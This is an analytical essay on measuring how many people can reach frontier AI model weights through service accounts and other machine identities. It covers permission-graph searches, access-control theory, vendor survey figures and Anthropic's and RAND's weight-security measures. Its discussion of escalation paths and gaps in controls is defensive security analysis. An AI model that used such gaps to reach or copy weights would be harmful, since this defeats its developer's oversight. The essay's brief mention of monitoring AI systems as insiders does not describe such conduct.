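On cloud platforms, using one permission can create another, so the search has to update the graph as it goes. Hu and Khurshid's software passes permissions along the existing arrows until nothing changes, then checks whether any permission now lets the person add an arrow, such as by taking on a new role. If so, it adds the arrow and repeats the process. It reports a route only if it has found every step. They tested it on two real company configurations, with 158 and 251 users, roles and services. Both contained at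 least one route of five or more steps, and the existing tools they compared it with had missed routes in these configurations.

Hu and Khurshid also built a version for customers who won't show an outsider their full configuration. It sends the customer questions about whether a particular user, role or service has a particular permission, and the customer can answer or decline. Because the software relies only on confirmed answers, the routes it reports are real, but it may miss others. An outside auditor who used this approach to examine access to a developer's weights could establish a minimum for the effective human count, but not a maximum.

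### Why nobody can always say who could ever gain access

The effective human count depends on current permissions. A regulator might prefer to know who could ever gain access, after any sequence of future grants, new accounts and role changes. In 1976, three computer scientists proved that no general method can determine this.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes permissions with a table called an access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, something that can act, such as a running program. Each column stands for an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. Subjects change the table through commands. A command checks whether certain rights are present, and if so, it can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. In the paper's example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data. As their owner,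 he then gives Joe the right to execute Code and read Data.

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, run from a given starting table, could put a particular right into a cell that lacks it. Harrison and his colleagues showed that no algorithm can answer every such question. Their proof used the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will eventually reach its final state.

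Harrison and his colleagues showed how to build a permission system that imitates any Turing machine:

- Each subject stands for one square of the tape, and each owns the next, which puts the squares in order.
- A right that a subject holds over itself records the symbol on its square. Another such right records the machine's current state and marks the square it is reading.
- For each of the machine's rules, the system has commands that check for the matching rights and rewrite them.
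- If the machine moves past the last square it has used, a command creates a new subject.

The right that represents the final state appears in the table only if the Turing machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could answer every safety question could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state, and no algorithm can do that. Applying the same argument to a Turing machine that can simulate all others gives a single permission system for which no algorithm can answer every safety question.

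Tripunitara and Li's later paper, *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, identifies two errors in the 1976 paper. The first concerns how hard the problem is for a very simple class of systems. The second is a faulty conversion between the general question and the narrower question of whether a right to one particular object could spread. The narrower question is the one that matters for a developer worried about one set of weights. Tripunitara and Li give a valid conversion and show that this question is undecidable too.

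Harrison and colleagues pointed out that their result doesn't rule out answers in particular cases. They gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, although they considered such systems unrealistic. If commands can't create anything new, an algorithm can always find the answer, but in the worst case it probably needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the table. Banning creation would also be impractical on a training cluster, where users create service accounts for single tasks.

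The graph method avoids the problem because it has a limited number of points and a fixed list of powers that count as control, so the search always ends. However, it covers only the powers on that list. If the cloud provider adds a service that lets users attach machine identities in a new way, the team has to add that power to the list, or the count will be too low without any warning.

Harrison and his colleagues also noticed that trusted people can make the safety question trivial. A file's owner can always give rights away, so every file with an owner would fail the test. They suggested removing the owner, and anyone else the owner trusts not to pass the right on, before running the test. An effective human count should include these people, because a trusted administrator can still turn against the company or lose control of an account. But it is useful to run the search without them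 as well. In the worked example, leaving out the three administrators gives a count of 72, so nearly all of the exposure remains even if the developer trusts them completely.

### The take-grant model

Researchers responded to the 1976 result by looking for simpler systems whose safety questions have answers. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that even simple permission rules can interact in very complex ways, so informal arguments about security often overlook something. The take-grant model, which they helped to develop, has just four rules:

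- **Take:** if Ann has the "take" right over something, she can copy any right it holds.
- **Grant:** if Ann has the "grant" right over something, she can give it any right she holds.
- **Create:** Ann can create something new and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** Ann can delete her own rights over something.

With these rules, an algorithm can check whether a person could ever gain a right. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of points and arrows, even though people may create any number of new things.

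In this model, a right can spread among people who all cooperate along any unbroken chain of take and grant arrows, whichever way each arrow points. Suppose that Bea can read the weights and has the take right over Ann, while Ann has no rights over Bea. Ann can still get the right to read the weights. She first creates a folder over which she has both take and grant rights. Bea takes the grant right over the folder from Ann and uses it to give the folder her own right to read the weights. Ann then takes that right from the folder.

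A test that assumes full cooperation is much easier to pass than one that requires acting alone, so this algorithm would produce a far larger number than the effective human count. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) added a stricter test for theft, in which nobody who originally holds a right may grant it to anyone. Other people can still help the thief, and an original holder can still help in other ways, perhaps after being tricked.

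#### The fewest conspirators

Snyder then worked out how to find the smallest number of people who have to act for someone to gain a right. Each person has an access set, which is the person and everything they can take rights from or give rights to without help. A second graph contains only people, with a line between any two whose access sets overlap in a way that lets a right pass between them. The fewest conspirators needed is the number of people on the shortest path in this graph from the person who wants the right to someone who can supply it, counting both ends.

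A lecture in UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) works through an example with 12 points, labelled with letters. Person x wants to read object z, and only e has the right to read it. The right reaches x in five steps:

1. e grants the right to d.
2. c takes it from d.
3. c grants it to b.
4. b grants it to a.
5. x takes it from a.

The four people who act in this sequence are e, c, b and x. The points d and a only hold the right temporarily, so they don't count as conspirators. No shorter path exists, so x needs at least three helpers to obtain the right.

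The effective human count is the number of people who can reach the weights alone, which makes each of them the only conspirator. The 125 other committers in the worked example need a second person. A developer could also count the people who need three conspirators, and so on, but these counts would soon include most of the company and be of little use for judging risk. Snyder counts users, so a machine identity that runs an engineer's code shouldn't count as a second conspirator. An engineer who reaches the weights through three machine identities in a row therefore counts as one conspirator.

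The model is too simple for some permissions that companies use. Each of its rules has one person acting, so it can't directly express the deployer's requirement for any two committers. Dacier and Deswarte objected that it also can't limit what a person passes on, since anyone with the grant right can give away everything they hold. It can't represent a team lead who may share test results but not checkpoints, for example. However, the doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concluded that an extended version of the model can find security flaws in existing systems.

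Weights raise a further difficulty because an employee can download a checkpoint and hand it to a colleague without changing anyone's permissions. *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) extended the conspirator count from rights to information and found how many people must act for information to travel from one person to another. It also used the result to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft. Snyder had left a similar question open, and noted that conspirators could hide their part by deleting the rights they had used.

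### What a snapshot misses

A count of the people behind a machine identity is accurate only for the time when the permissions were read. If an administrator gives a contractor control of the copier on Friday night and removes it on Monday morning, a check run every Wednesday will miss the contractor. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) describes patterns of growing privilege as "invisible to point-in-time analysis."

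Regular rotations cause the same problem. Suppose 12 engineers take weekly turns on call for the serving system, and only the one on duty can control it. Any snapshot includes only one of them, but over three months all 12 have had a week in which they could have copied the weights. A developer can keep old snapshots and count everyone who had a path to the weights at any time during the period. It should report that figure separately from the number of people with access today.

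Dunagan and colleagues faced this problem with logins, which are temporary. They cautiously treated every login in their 8.5 days of data as permanent, on the assumption that people tend to log in to the same machines again. They also tested the opposite assumption, that an intruder could use a login only at the moment it occurred. Even then, in the median case, the intruder could take over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days, so the cautious assumption did not alone account for the exposure.

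The data for a snapshot can also be out of date when it arrives. The same researchers' systems checked administrator rights on each machine only periodically, so they could miss recent changes. On a cloud platform, a snapshot may combine a list of roles from one hour with a list of group members from another, showing a state that may never have existed.

Unknown software flaws create paths that don't appear in any list of permissions. If the serving system has a flaw that lets a user run code on it, the graph should have an arrow to it from everyone who can send it a request, possibly the whole public. The team can't draw that arrow until somebody finds the flaw, but it can find out how bad such a flaw would be by adding a hypothetical arrow to each machine identity in turn and checking whether it leads to the weights.

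A graph with yes-or-no arrows also doesn't show how difficult a path is. Dacier and Deswarte suggested weighting each arrow by how likely someone is to succeed in using it, so that a dictionary password would count as easier to guess than a well-chosen one. They acknowledged that this raised unsolved theoretical problems. The graph can also overcount people, since a firewall may block a route that the permissions allow.

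A thief with an engineer's password and security key, or with a token copied from the engineer's laptop, can follow the same arrows in the graph as the engineer. The effective human count doesn't include the thief, but it indicates how many people the thief could target. In the worked example, a thief could try any of 75 people, and the 54 who only run evaluations may not know that their accounts are worth stealing.

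In the Windows network that Dunagan and his colleagues studied, anyone who administered a machine could act as whoever was logged in to it. If the same is true at an AI developer, the support staff who manage employees' laptops can also reach the weights through any of the 75 people. The worked example doesn't count these staff. A developer that publishes an effective human count should state which kinds of control it includes, because counting only the people who control the evaluation script could give a very different number from counting the support staff too.

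## What has been measured about machine identities in large organisations

Most published figures on machine identities count accounts and credentials, not the people who control them. Nearly all come from companies that sell identity security and gain customers if the numbers look alarming. The figures all show that software has far more accounts than employees do, but the ratio varies widely, partly because the companies count different things.

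### Machine identities per employee

Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* reports an average of 109 machine identities for every human one. The market research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers in 20 countries for the company in March and April 2026. The total includes service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens and AI agents, so a program with a service account, a key and a certificate could count three times. Taken literally, this definition would also count every hourly token of a long training run as a separate identity. The ratio is based on respondents' estimates rather than an inventory of accounts, and about 86 percent of the respondents were executives or senior managers.

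Jarmolowicz (2026), who works for a distributor of security software, reports in *Non-human identities are outnumbering humans. Can your controls keep up?* that the ratio was 82 to 1 a year earlier. The apparent increase is hard to interpret because AI agents make up 79 of the 109 machine identities per employee, leaving 30 of other kinds. Unless agents already made up at least 52 of the 82, respondents reported fewer service accounts, keys and certificates per employee than the year before. That would be odd, since they also expected machine identities to increase by 77 percent in the next 12 months. Respondents may have changed what they count.

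Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, uses data from its customers' cloud accounts instead of survey answers. Its *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) gives averages of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts per organisation, a ratio of about 45 to 1. The report calls this a "40,000x difference", but 40,000 is roughly the result of subtracting one average from the other. When Sysdig excluded the 11 percent of organisations with excessive counts, the averages fell to 152 users and 5,330 service accounts, or 35 to 1. Sysdig (2026) reported that human users made up 2.8 percent of managed cloud identities, which also works out at about 35 machine identities per user.

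Even these counts of users are unreliable. Sysdig found that an employee with access to six Microsoft applications could appear as seven users on Azure. Nearly 15 percent of organisations had no user accounts, probably because their employees log in to the cloud through an outside sign-on service. If a company switched to such a service, its ratio of machine identities to users would rise sharply, even though the same people could still open the same files.

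Other sellers give ratios both below and above this range. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on managing machine identities, collects several, including an average of 20 to 1, a conservative estimate of 17 to 1 and a high of 96 to 1 in financial services. CIO Influence reported a claim by ManageEngine, which makes IT management software, that ratios commonly exceed 100 to 1 and approach 500 to 1 in some sectors.

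### A year of permissions in one Azure tenant

In an academic study, Parisel followed the machine identities in one large organisation's Azure tenant, its separate area of Microsoft's cloud, for about a year. At the start, about 11,000 had at least one permission. Another 20,000 appeared or became active again later. Roughly 100 snapshots recorded what each identity could do.

Parisel groups identities that have the same roles at the same level of the tenant, such as a subscription (a large division of the tenant) or a resource group (a smaller division within a subscription). Two accounts that can read different subscriptions therefore fall into the same group. This simplifies the analysis of 31,000 identities, but it could group an account that reads model weights with one that reads marketing photographs. A security team looking for routes to the weights would have to add the resource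 names back in.

Parisel observed about 12,000 of the newer identities for long enough to follow their development. Some 99.2 percent came to have the same permission profile as an identity from the original population, and nearly all of these had it when they first appeared. One would expect this if the organisation created accounts from templates. Thousands of new accounts can therefore add few new kinds of access.

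#### Permissions that come and go

Parisel then looked for identities that moved between profiles and back again. Azure's standard roles include Reader, which can view resources, Contributor, which can also change them, and Owner, which can also give other people access. The study distinguishes three patterns:

| Pattern | Movement between profiles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monolith | None | Always Reader |
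| Oscillator | A loop in which every step also occurs in reverse | Reader to Contributor and back |
| Ratchet | A loop with at least one step that never occurs directly in reverse | Reader to Owner, then Contributor, then Reader |

An identity in a "ratchet" loop returns to its earlier permissions by a different route, although the word suggests permissions that only grow. Parisel considers these loops the most dangerous because an administrator who wants to reduce an identity's permissions may have to pass through another powerful role on the way.

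Most of the tenant was stable. Parisel combined groups into families when their permissions became identical, and 88.7 percent of the families contained only one profile at the end of the study. In the largest family, with about 1,200 identities, 132 (11 percent) repeatedly showed the ratchet pattern. Those 132 were about 0.4 percent of all the identities in the study.

The strongest cases showed the pattern in 18 of 21 observation periods of different lengths. These periods all end at the same snapshot, and the longer ones contain the shorter ones, although Parisel calls them independent. A single loop near the end of the year could therefore appear in many of them, so the 18 results are weaker evidence of a lasting pattern than independent results would be.

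Five identities in a smaller family of about 20 also showed the pattern, all following the same kind of loop. Parisel suggests a common cause, such as a shared automated process. However, these five do not seem to have gained any privilege. Parisel encodes each loop as a product of fractions, in which any step that changes the risk score contributes a prime number above 30. The code for this loop is 1/30, or 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/5, so none of its steps changed the score.

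Parisel recommends rating each identity by the highest privilege in its loop, because a single snapshot shows only where the identity currently is in that loop. If eval-reader had permission to read checkpoints for one day each month, it would count as a reader of checkpoints all month.

Comparing the totals from two snapshots can also mislead. If two accounts swap permissions between Monday and Thursday, the number of accounts with each profile stays the same, but a different team may now control the account that can read the weights. To catch this, an auditor has to follow each account individually. Even Parisel's snapshots were three or four days apart on average, so they could miss permissions that lasted less time than that.

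Parisel also tested whether 21 snapshots were enough to predict which identities in the largest family would keep showing the ratchet pattern. The method flagged 95 identities correctly with no false alarms, and missed about 19 percent of those it should have found. The test used the same year of data to make the predictions and to check them, so the method may do worse on new data. The larger limitations, which Parisel acknowledges, are that the results come from one tenant and don't establish that the loops lead to security incidents. The study also has no data on who controls the identities.

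### Permissions that programs don't need

Some control paths exist only because developers gave a program more permissions than it uses. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, examined 789 open-source applications written for Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small programs on demand. Their software worked out from each application's code which permissions its requests needed and compared these with the permissions the developers had granted. They found excess permissions in 47.7 percent of the applications. On average, an application had about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two.

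Wildcards account for much of this excess. A developer who grants `s3:*` lets a function perform all 106 operations on Amazon's S3 storage, when it may only need to read one file. Sharing one policy among several functions also gives them permissions they don't need. In one task-management application, five functions shared six permissions although each needed only one, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. On Yeboah-Duako and Datta's measure of excess, applications with one policy for all functions averaged about 96, compared with 3.6 for those with a separate policy for each function.

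Excess permissions can also give access to other machine identities. In 18.8 percent of the applications, functions had unneeded permissions, such as PassRole, that could help someone gain further privileges. In a graph of access to weights, each such permission could add an arrow that the company could remove without breaking anything. The applications were public GitHub projects, though, and a large company with a security team may grant permissions more carefully.

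Mistakes in policies that the cloud provider writes can affect even careful customers. Yeboah-Duako and Datta cite a case from December 2021, when AWS mistakenly added permission to read stored files to a policy for its own support service. AWS had intended the policy to give access only to metadata, such as a file's name and size. A customer's list of direct readers could have become wrong that day even if the customer had changed nothing.

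### How often intruders use machine identities

SpyCloud's *2026 Identity Threat Report* (2026) presents a survey of 750 security leaders and practitioners at organisations with at least 500 employees. SpyCloud sells protection against stolen credentials and conducted the survey in June 2026. Among organisations that had suffered an identity-related incident in the past year, 31 percent named machine identities as the most common way in. Phishing and other social engineering came second, at 17 percent.

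Muncaster (2026), in *NHIs Now the Number One Corporate Entry Point for Hackers*, reported that machine identities accounted for 31 percent of intrusions. However, organisations in the survey named their most common entry route, which doesn't establish each route's share of intrusions. Affected organisations averaged eight incidents, and an organisation with eight could name machine identities as the most common route even if only three incidents began that way. The real share could be higher or lower than 31 percent.

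The ranking also depends on how SpyCloud groups the answers. Its broad category for machine identities covers API keys, tokens and service accounts that are exposed, compromised or have too many permissions, while attacks on employees are split into several smaller categories. Phishing, stolen session cookies or tokens, and exposed or weak credentials add up to 47 percent. Some of those credentials may belong to software, but many will belong to people.

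Sophos, another security company, surveyed 5,000 IT and security leaders and got different results. Its report, *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), found that weak management of machine identities contributed to 41 percent of identity breaches. According to Security Management, a trade magazine, the same survey traced more than 60 percent to weak management of human identities. The figures overlap because a breach could have several causes, but they suggest that a developer can't protect its weights by concentrating on machine identities alone.

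#### Confidence and monitoring

In SpyCloud's survey, 95 percent of organisations agreed that they had adequate visibility of exposed machine identities, but Muncaster reports that only 36 percent monitored them. Both answers can be true, because an organisation can have a list of its service accounts without watching for their stolen credentials. Most of these organisations would still be unlikely to notice quickly if someone copied a key that could read their most valuable files.

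Managers tend to be more confident in their organisation's identity controls than practitioners are. ManageEngine found that 80 percent of top leaders believed their organisation tracked dormant machine accounts, while barely half of practitioners confirmed it. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, 54 percent of top executives thought their organisation was completely effective at continuously limiting permissions to what each identity needs, and 61 percent of practitioners disagreed. An AI developer's statement about access to its weights would be more credible if it were based on permission data rather than on a questionnaire that managers filled in.

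Reviews can also miss machine identities because of how organisations define their terms. Palo Alto Networks asked what respondents' organisations meant by a "privileged identity", the kind of account that usually gets the closest scrutiny. 15 percent chose the definition that included any machine identity with access to sensitive data, while 39 percent chose one limited to top-level IT administrators. Under the narrower definition, a review of privileged identities would leave out eval-reader even though it can read every checkpoint.

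### Why the ratio doesn't give the number of people

None of these studies and surveys counts the machine identities that can read a frontier developer's weights, and none of the ratios comes from a government or a cloud provider. Applying a general ratio to an AI developer wouldn't make up for the missing count, because one machine identity can add dozens of people to those who can reach the weights and another can add none, as in the earlier worked example.

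Palo Alto Networks' respondents estimated, on average, that 42 percent of employees and 40 percent of machine identities had access to their organisation's data. In a company with 1,000 employees and 109,000 machine identities that matched these averages, 420 employees and 43,600 machine identities would have access, so machine identities would make up 99 percent of direct readers. Leaving outsiders aside, at most the other 580 employees could have access only through those machine identities. They could therefore make up anywhere from zero to 58 percent of all the people with access, and doubling the number of machine identities wouldn't change that range.

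Access to weights should be much narrower than access to company data in general, so more people could have access only through machine identities. If only eight of the 1,000 employees had personal permission to read the weights, up to 99.2 percent of employees could have this hidden access. The actual share would depend on who controlled the machine identities.

Suppose a team of eight starts 1,000 evaluation jobs in a day, each under its own short-lived service account. If nobody else controls those accounts, they add at most eight people to those who can read the weights, and none if the team already could. A single service account that 400 researchers can attach to their jobs could add all 400. The first arrangement looks worse when measured by the ratio of machine identities to people, but the second exposes the weights to far more people.

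Old credentials make it even harder to count the people behind machine identities. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reports that the share of AWS IAM users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2026. An IAM user is an AWS account with long-term credentials that a person or a program can use. Some former employees may still have working keys, but their names won't appear in a list of current permissions.

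Many companies already have software that could produce a more useful number. Analysing graphs of permissions has become standard practice in enterprise security, according to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026). Tools such as BloodHound draw these graphs from Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of a company's accounts and machines. Security teams normally use the graphs to find routes to the network's most powerful administrators. An AI developer would have to make the weights the target instead, and add the cloud, cluster and build permissions that Active Directory doesn't contain.

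## What frontier developers say about who and what can reach their weights

Only the developer can fully search its own permissions, so outsiders have to rely on what it publishes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a series of documents since 2023 describing how it protects their weights. Its rules for employees are fairly specific, but it has published much less about software that reads the weights.

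### Two-party control

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended "two-party control" for all systems that develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and compared it to a vault that opens only when two people use two keys. Under this design, nobody has persistent access to the most critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason and gets access for a limited time.

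In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the weights by combining this approval process with mandatory review of production code. The code review matters because limits on employees' own access don't stop someone from reaching the weights by changing code that can access them. The plan also included research tools that work without direct access to the weights, and required the security team to review every infrastructure change.

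Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures in place when the company released Claude Opus 4 that May. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass casualties. The security measures consist of more than 100 new controls, most of them meant to protect the weights. Two-party control applies to "any employee needing access to model weights". The employee authenticates with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

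An unattended program can't follow these steps, and its reads are too frequent for people to approve one by one. A developer could instead have two people approve a job's code and settings once, then let the job read the weights whenever it runs. Anthropic may do this, but its ASL-3 report doesn't mention service accounts or explain how automated jobs get permission.

Temporary access also makes the named headcount harder to define. Suppose 40 employees may request access to the weights, 12 received it last month, three have it now and nobody has it permanently. The developer could truthfully say that 40, 12, three or zero people have access.

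Two-party control makes the software more important, whichever number the developer chooses. Someone who needs a colleague's approval can't reach the weights alone, so outside approved sessions the effective human count excludes them unless they also have a control path. In the earlier worked example, putting personal permission under two-party control would remove at most two of the 75 people, just as revoking it would. Everyone left would be an administrator or someone who controls a machine identity.

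### Which controls apply to software

The six types of attack Anthropic considered include privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access expands it until they can reach the weights, and attacks on the build systems that produce its software. Several of its controls restrict machine identities or the people behind them, though the company doesn't describe the controls that way.

| Control in the ASL-3 report | What it restricts | Effect on an account like eval-reader |
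|---|---|---|
| Two-party control | Employees who request access to the weights | None described |
| Signed changes, code owners and extra reviews | People who change certain code | Fewer people can change what it runs, if its code is covered |
| Build pipeline with signature verification | Software that the company builds and deploys | Harder to swap its program for an unapproved one |
| List of approved software for company devices | Programs on employees' computers | Indirect protection for the people who control it |
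| Outbound bandwidth limits | Data leaving the secure environment | Limits how fast it can send weights out |
| Access approval for deployments at partners | Deployments on other companies' machines | May cover the accounts of serving systems there |

The code rules do the most to reduce the number of people behind a machine identity. Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on changes, names a responsible team for critical code and requires additional reviews for some changes, with Claude assisting on routine ones. Signatures help investigators by linking a line of code to the key of whoever submitted it, even if a colleague later starts the job. But these rules cover repositories that contain "model weights and security infrastructure". If eval-reader's script is in an ordinary research repository, each of the 60 engineers who can edit it may still be able to do so alone.

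Signature verification in the build pipeline uses SLSA, an industry framework for recording how software was built. It can show that a program came from the approved pipeline, but not that the program is harmless. An engineer who gets a malicious change through review will end up with a correctly signed program, and so may someone who controls the pipeline. Both still belong in the graph of access to the weights.

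The bandwidth limits apply to people and programs alike, so a thief using eval-reader's credentials would face the same delay as one using an employee's password. Because the weights are so large, a low limit gives the security team more time to notice a theft. A two-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours to copy out at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult.

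These limits don't change how many people can reach the weights inside the secure environment. They are also hard to apply to a job that delivers new models to a cloud partner, because it has to send out complete copies. It presumably needs a higher limit or a separate route, so control of it would be especially valuable to a thief.

Fake weights can expose misuse of a machine identity that would otherwise look normal. An extra read of a real checkpoint by eval-reader attracts no attention, but the evaluation job that uses this identity has no reason to open a decoy. An alarm on the decoy would work whether the intruder was using a person's account or a program's. Anthropic included fake weights in its 2024 plan, and its ASL-3 report lists decoys among its monitoring tools.

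#### Partners and exceptions

Anthropic also runs its models on other companies' machines and requires those companies to have equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person, role-based access, audit logs and "access approval controls for model deployments". This last requirement comes closest to a rule for machine identities, because approving a deployment in effect allows the servers to load the weights. Anthropic doesn't say who gives the approval or whether it covers servers that the orchestrator adds later.

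Anthropic's list of unfinished work begins with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that it has exceptions, but it doesn't give their number or type. An exception for one old laptop might add a single person to the effective human count, while one that lets researchers' jobs read checkpoints without a second approval could add hundreds. Automated jobs are obvious candidates because they couldn't work under the employee procedure, but nothing Anthropic has published confirms that they have exceptions.

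### Who counts as an insider

Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promises protection against basic insiders, whom it defines as those without persistent or time-limited access to "systems that process model weights". The standard excludes sophisticated insiders, who have persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access, and any insider working for a state. The exclusion was narrower until 14 May 2025, covering explicitly only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

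The definition depends on access to systems that process the weights, not permission to read them, and this could greatly change how many people the standard excludes. In the worked example, eight employees are authorised to read the weights. If only they are sophisticated insiders, the standard includes protection against the other 67 people in the effective count. But 64 of those 67 control a machine identity that reads the weights. An engineer who logs in to the serving machines clearly has access to a system that processes weights. One who only edits a script in a code repository is harder to classify. Depending on how the definition is interpreted, the standard could exclude anywhere from eight of the 75 people to all of them.

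The words "can request" may widen the exclusion further. If any employee can submit a request under two-party control, the definition, read literally, makes every employee a sophisticated insider, including those whose requests the company would always refuse. The broader the definition, the fewer people the company promises to guard against.

Anthropic employees and outside critics later argued in public over whether the definition includes staff at the cloud companies that host Claude. Many of those staff can get to the machines, but few, if any, are authorised to read the weights. One critic guessed that the broader reading would include 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas the critic had expected 50 to 100 from the policy. An Anthropic employee replied that he had understood the term to mean people authorised to access the weights, and didn't know why the policy was worded differently. Neither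 figure is based on Anthropic's records, but the definition is too ambiguous to be a good basis for a published count.

### RAND's advice on copies and people

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights advised developers to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls, and to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. Centralising copies also helps with machine identities. Each storage location needs its own permissions for the jobs that read and write checkpoints there, so with fewer locations, a security team has fewer permission lists to check and is less likely to miss a forgotten archive. But centralising won't reduce the effective human count if many people control a job that can read the central store. In the worked example, all 60 people behind the evaluation runner would keep their access.

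The second recommendation applies directly to the number of people named as having access. It works well if the people who lose permission have no other way to reach the weights, as when a company removes former project members from a storage system's access list.

RAND's security levels address software through rules on tracking services and reviewing code, but their numerical limits count only people. The third level's limit on people who can run arbitrary code against the weights resembles an effective human count, because it depends on what people can do with code.

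A developer that applies these limits strictly could find a problem with a machine identity. If the evaluation runner can write files to other machines, each of the 60 engineers who control it could use it to copy the weights, while RAND's limit is 20 people. The developer could fix this by requiring a second approval for the runner's code, which RAND already requires at the same level, or by stopping the runner from writing to other machines.

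Anthropic's ASL-3 standard lists RAND's report among the guidance to follow where appropriate. For more dangerous models, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's fourth level, although the company says it can't commit to this alone.

### The wording in 2026

In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, though the specific measures may change. Its recommendations for the most capable models are stricter about insiders than the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic proposes that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe, and it includes the chief executive among the people the controls should restrict. The recommendations would also cover an engineer who controls eval-reader, however one reads the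 older definition.

Other documents use terms that may or may not include software. In its summary of voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes two-party controls with "explicit per-user access validation" and multifactor authentication. "User" suggests a person here, since a program has no second factor to present. But a program can have a user account on Amazon's cloud, so the phrase leaves unclear how Anthropic treats service accounts.

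Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models in August 2026, with an appendix on weight security. The appendix lists ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is. The controls include two-party approval for access to the weights, bandwidth limits, restrictions on where weights can be stored in the cloud, and hourly re-authentication for "privileged cloud identities".

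Cloud providers use "identity" for both employees and service accounts. If this control applies to employees, an intruder who takes over an administrator's session loses it within an hour unless they can authenticate again. If it also applies to service accounts, it prevents long-lived credentials. But like other short lifetimes, it would hardly hinder an engineer who controls the program's code.

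Another of the ten controls has a clearer effect on machine identities because it rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations. If someone copied eval-reader's token to a home computer, the token wouldn't work for those operations. The control wouldn't stop an engineer who made the evaluation job misuse the token, because the request would come from an approved location.

ai.rud.is also reports that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. A caveat could describe a minor technical limitation or a large group of jobs exempt from two-party approval. Keeping such details from attackers is reasonable, but it means that a reader can't treat the list as evidence that every route to the weights has these protections. The appendix repeats that sophisticated insiders are outside the ASL-3 standard's scope.

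#### Monitoring services and removing raw access

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Previous goals* listed several ambitious security projects that the company might begin, two of which bear directly on machine identities. One would build models of normal behaviour and flag anomalies by "users and services", explicitly including software. The other would test a system in which all work with Anthropic's models, including internal research and training, goes through an API instead of using the raw weights. (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.)

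The API project would apply the arrangement suggested earlier for the evaluation runner to all work with the models, which could remove many direct readers. The machine identities behind the API would still need the weights, so whoever controls them would become more important. By April, Anthropic had chosen two other projects: a small prototype of its main systems under extreme security, and a method for checking which set of weights produced an output. Anthropic never described the list as complete, so it may be pursuing the rejected ideas elsewhere.

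In May, Anthropic doubted it could isolate its networks within one or two years. Building test environments led it to reconsider, and in October it said it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. Isolation could remove control paths that depend on logging in from the ordinary company network. It would be less effective against people whose code the company brings in through an approved process.

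By January 2027, Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The company already treats its AI systems as possible insiders, but the published goal doesn't mention ordinary service accounts. Comprehensive records should include what those accounts do, and would help investigators most if they linked each read of the weights to the job that made it and to the people who had changed that job's code.

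A developer can describe controls on its software without revealing much that would help an intruder. For example, OpenAI's 2024 statement about restricting access to its infrastructure pipelines identifies a type of machine identity, the people who might control it and the reason for limiting their number, but not which pipeline an intruder should target.

### The case for counting only named employees

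A developer that publishes only the number of named people with access can give several good reasons. One is that people, unlike service accounts, can be bribed or threatened. Anthropic considered the coercion of employees as a possible attack and listed continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles as a possible project. Vetting is intrusive and takes time, so a company can do it much more thoroughly for 20 people than for several hundred, and it can use the storage system's access list to decide whom to vet first.

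This is a good argument for counting people instead of accounts, as the effective human count also does, but a weaker one for leaving out people who have access through software. Someone could bribe one of the 54 engineers who reach the weights only through the evaluation runner, and if the company vets only the eight employees on its access list, it may know nothing about that engineer's debts. The named employees could still be more attractive targets because they know they have access and probably understand the storage system, whereas a briber would first have to discover what the evaluation engineer can do.

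The named headcount is also much easier to check. An auditor can reproduce it by comparing the access list with the company's employee records. To reproduce an effective human count, the auditor needs permission records from several platforms and has to decide which powers amount to control. Careful auditors could disagree about whether to include the support staff who manage employees' laptops, and a company that wanted a low number could choose a narrow definition. If access is temporary, the headcount also needs a definition, but the developer can give one in a sentence, such as the number of employees who may request access.

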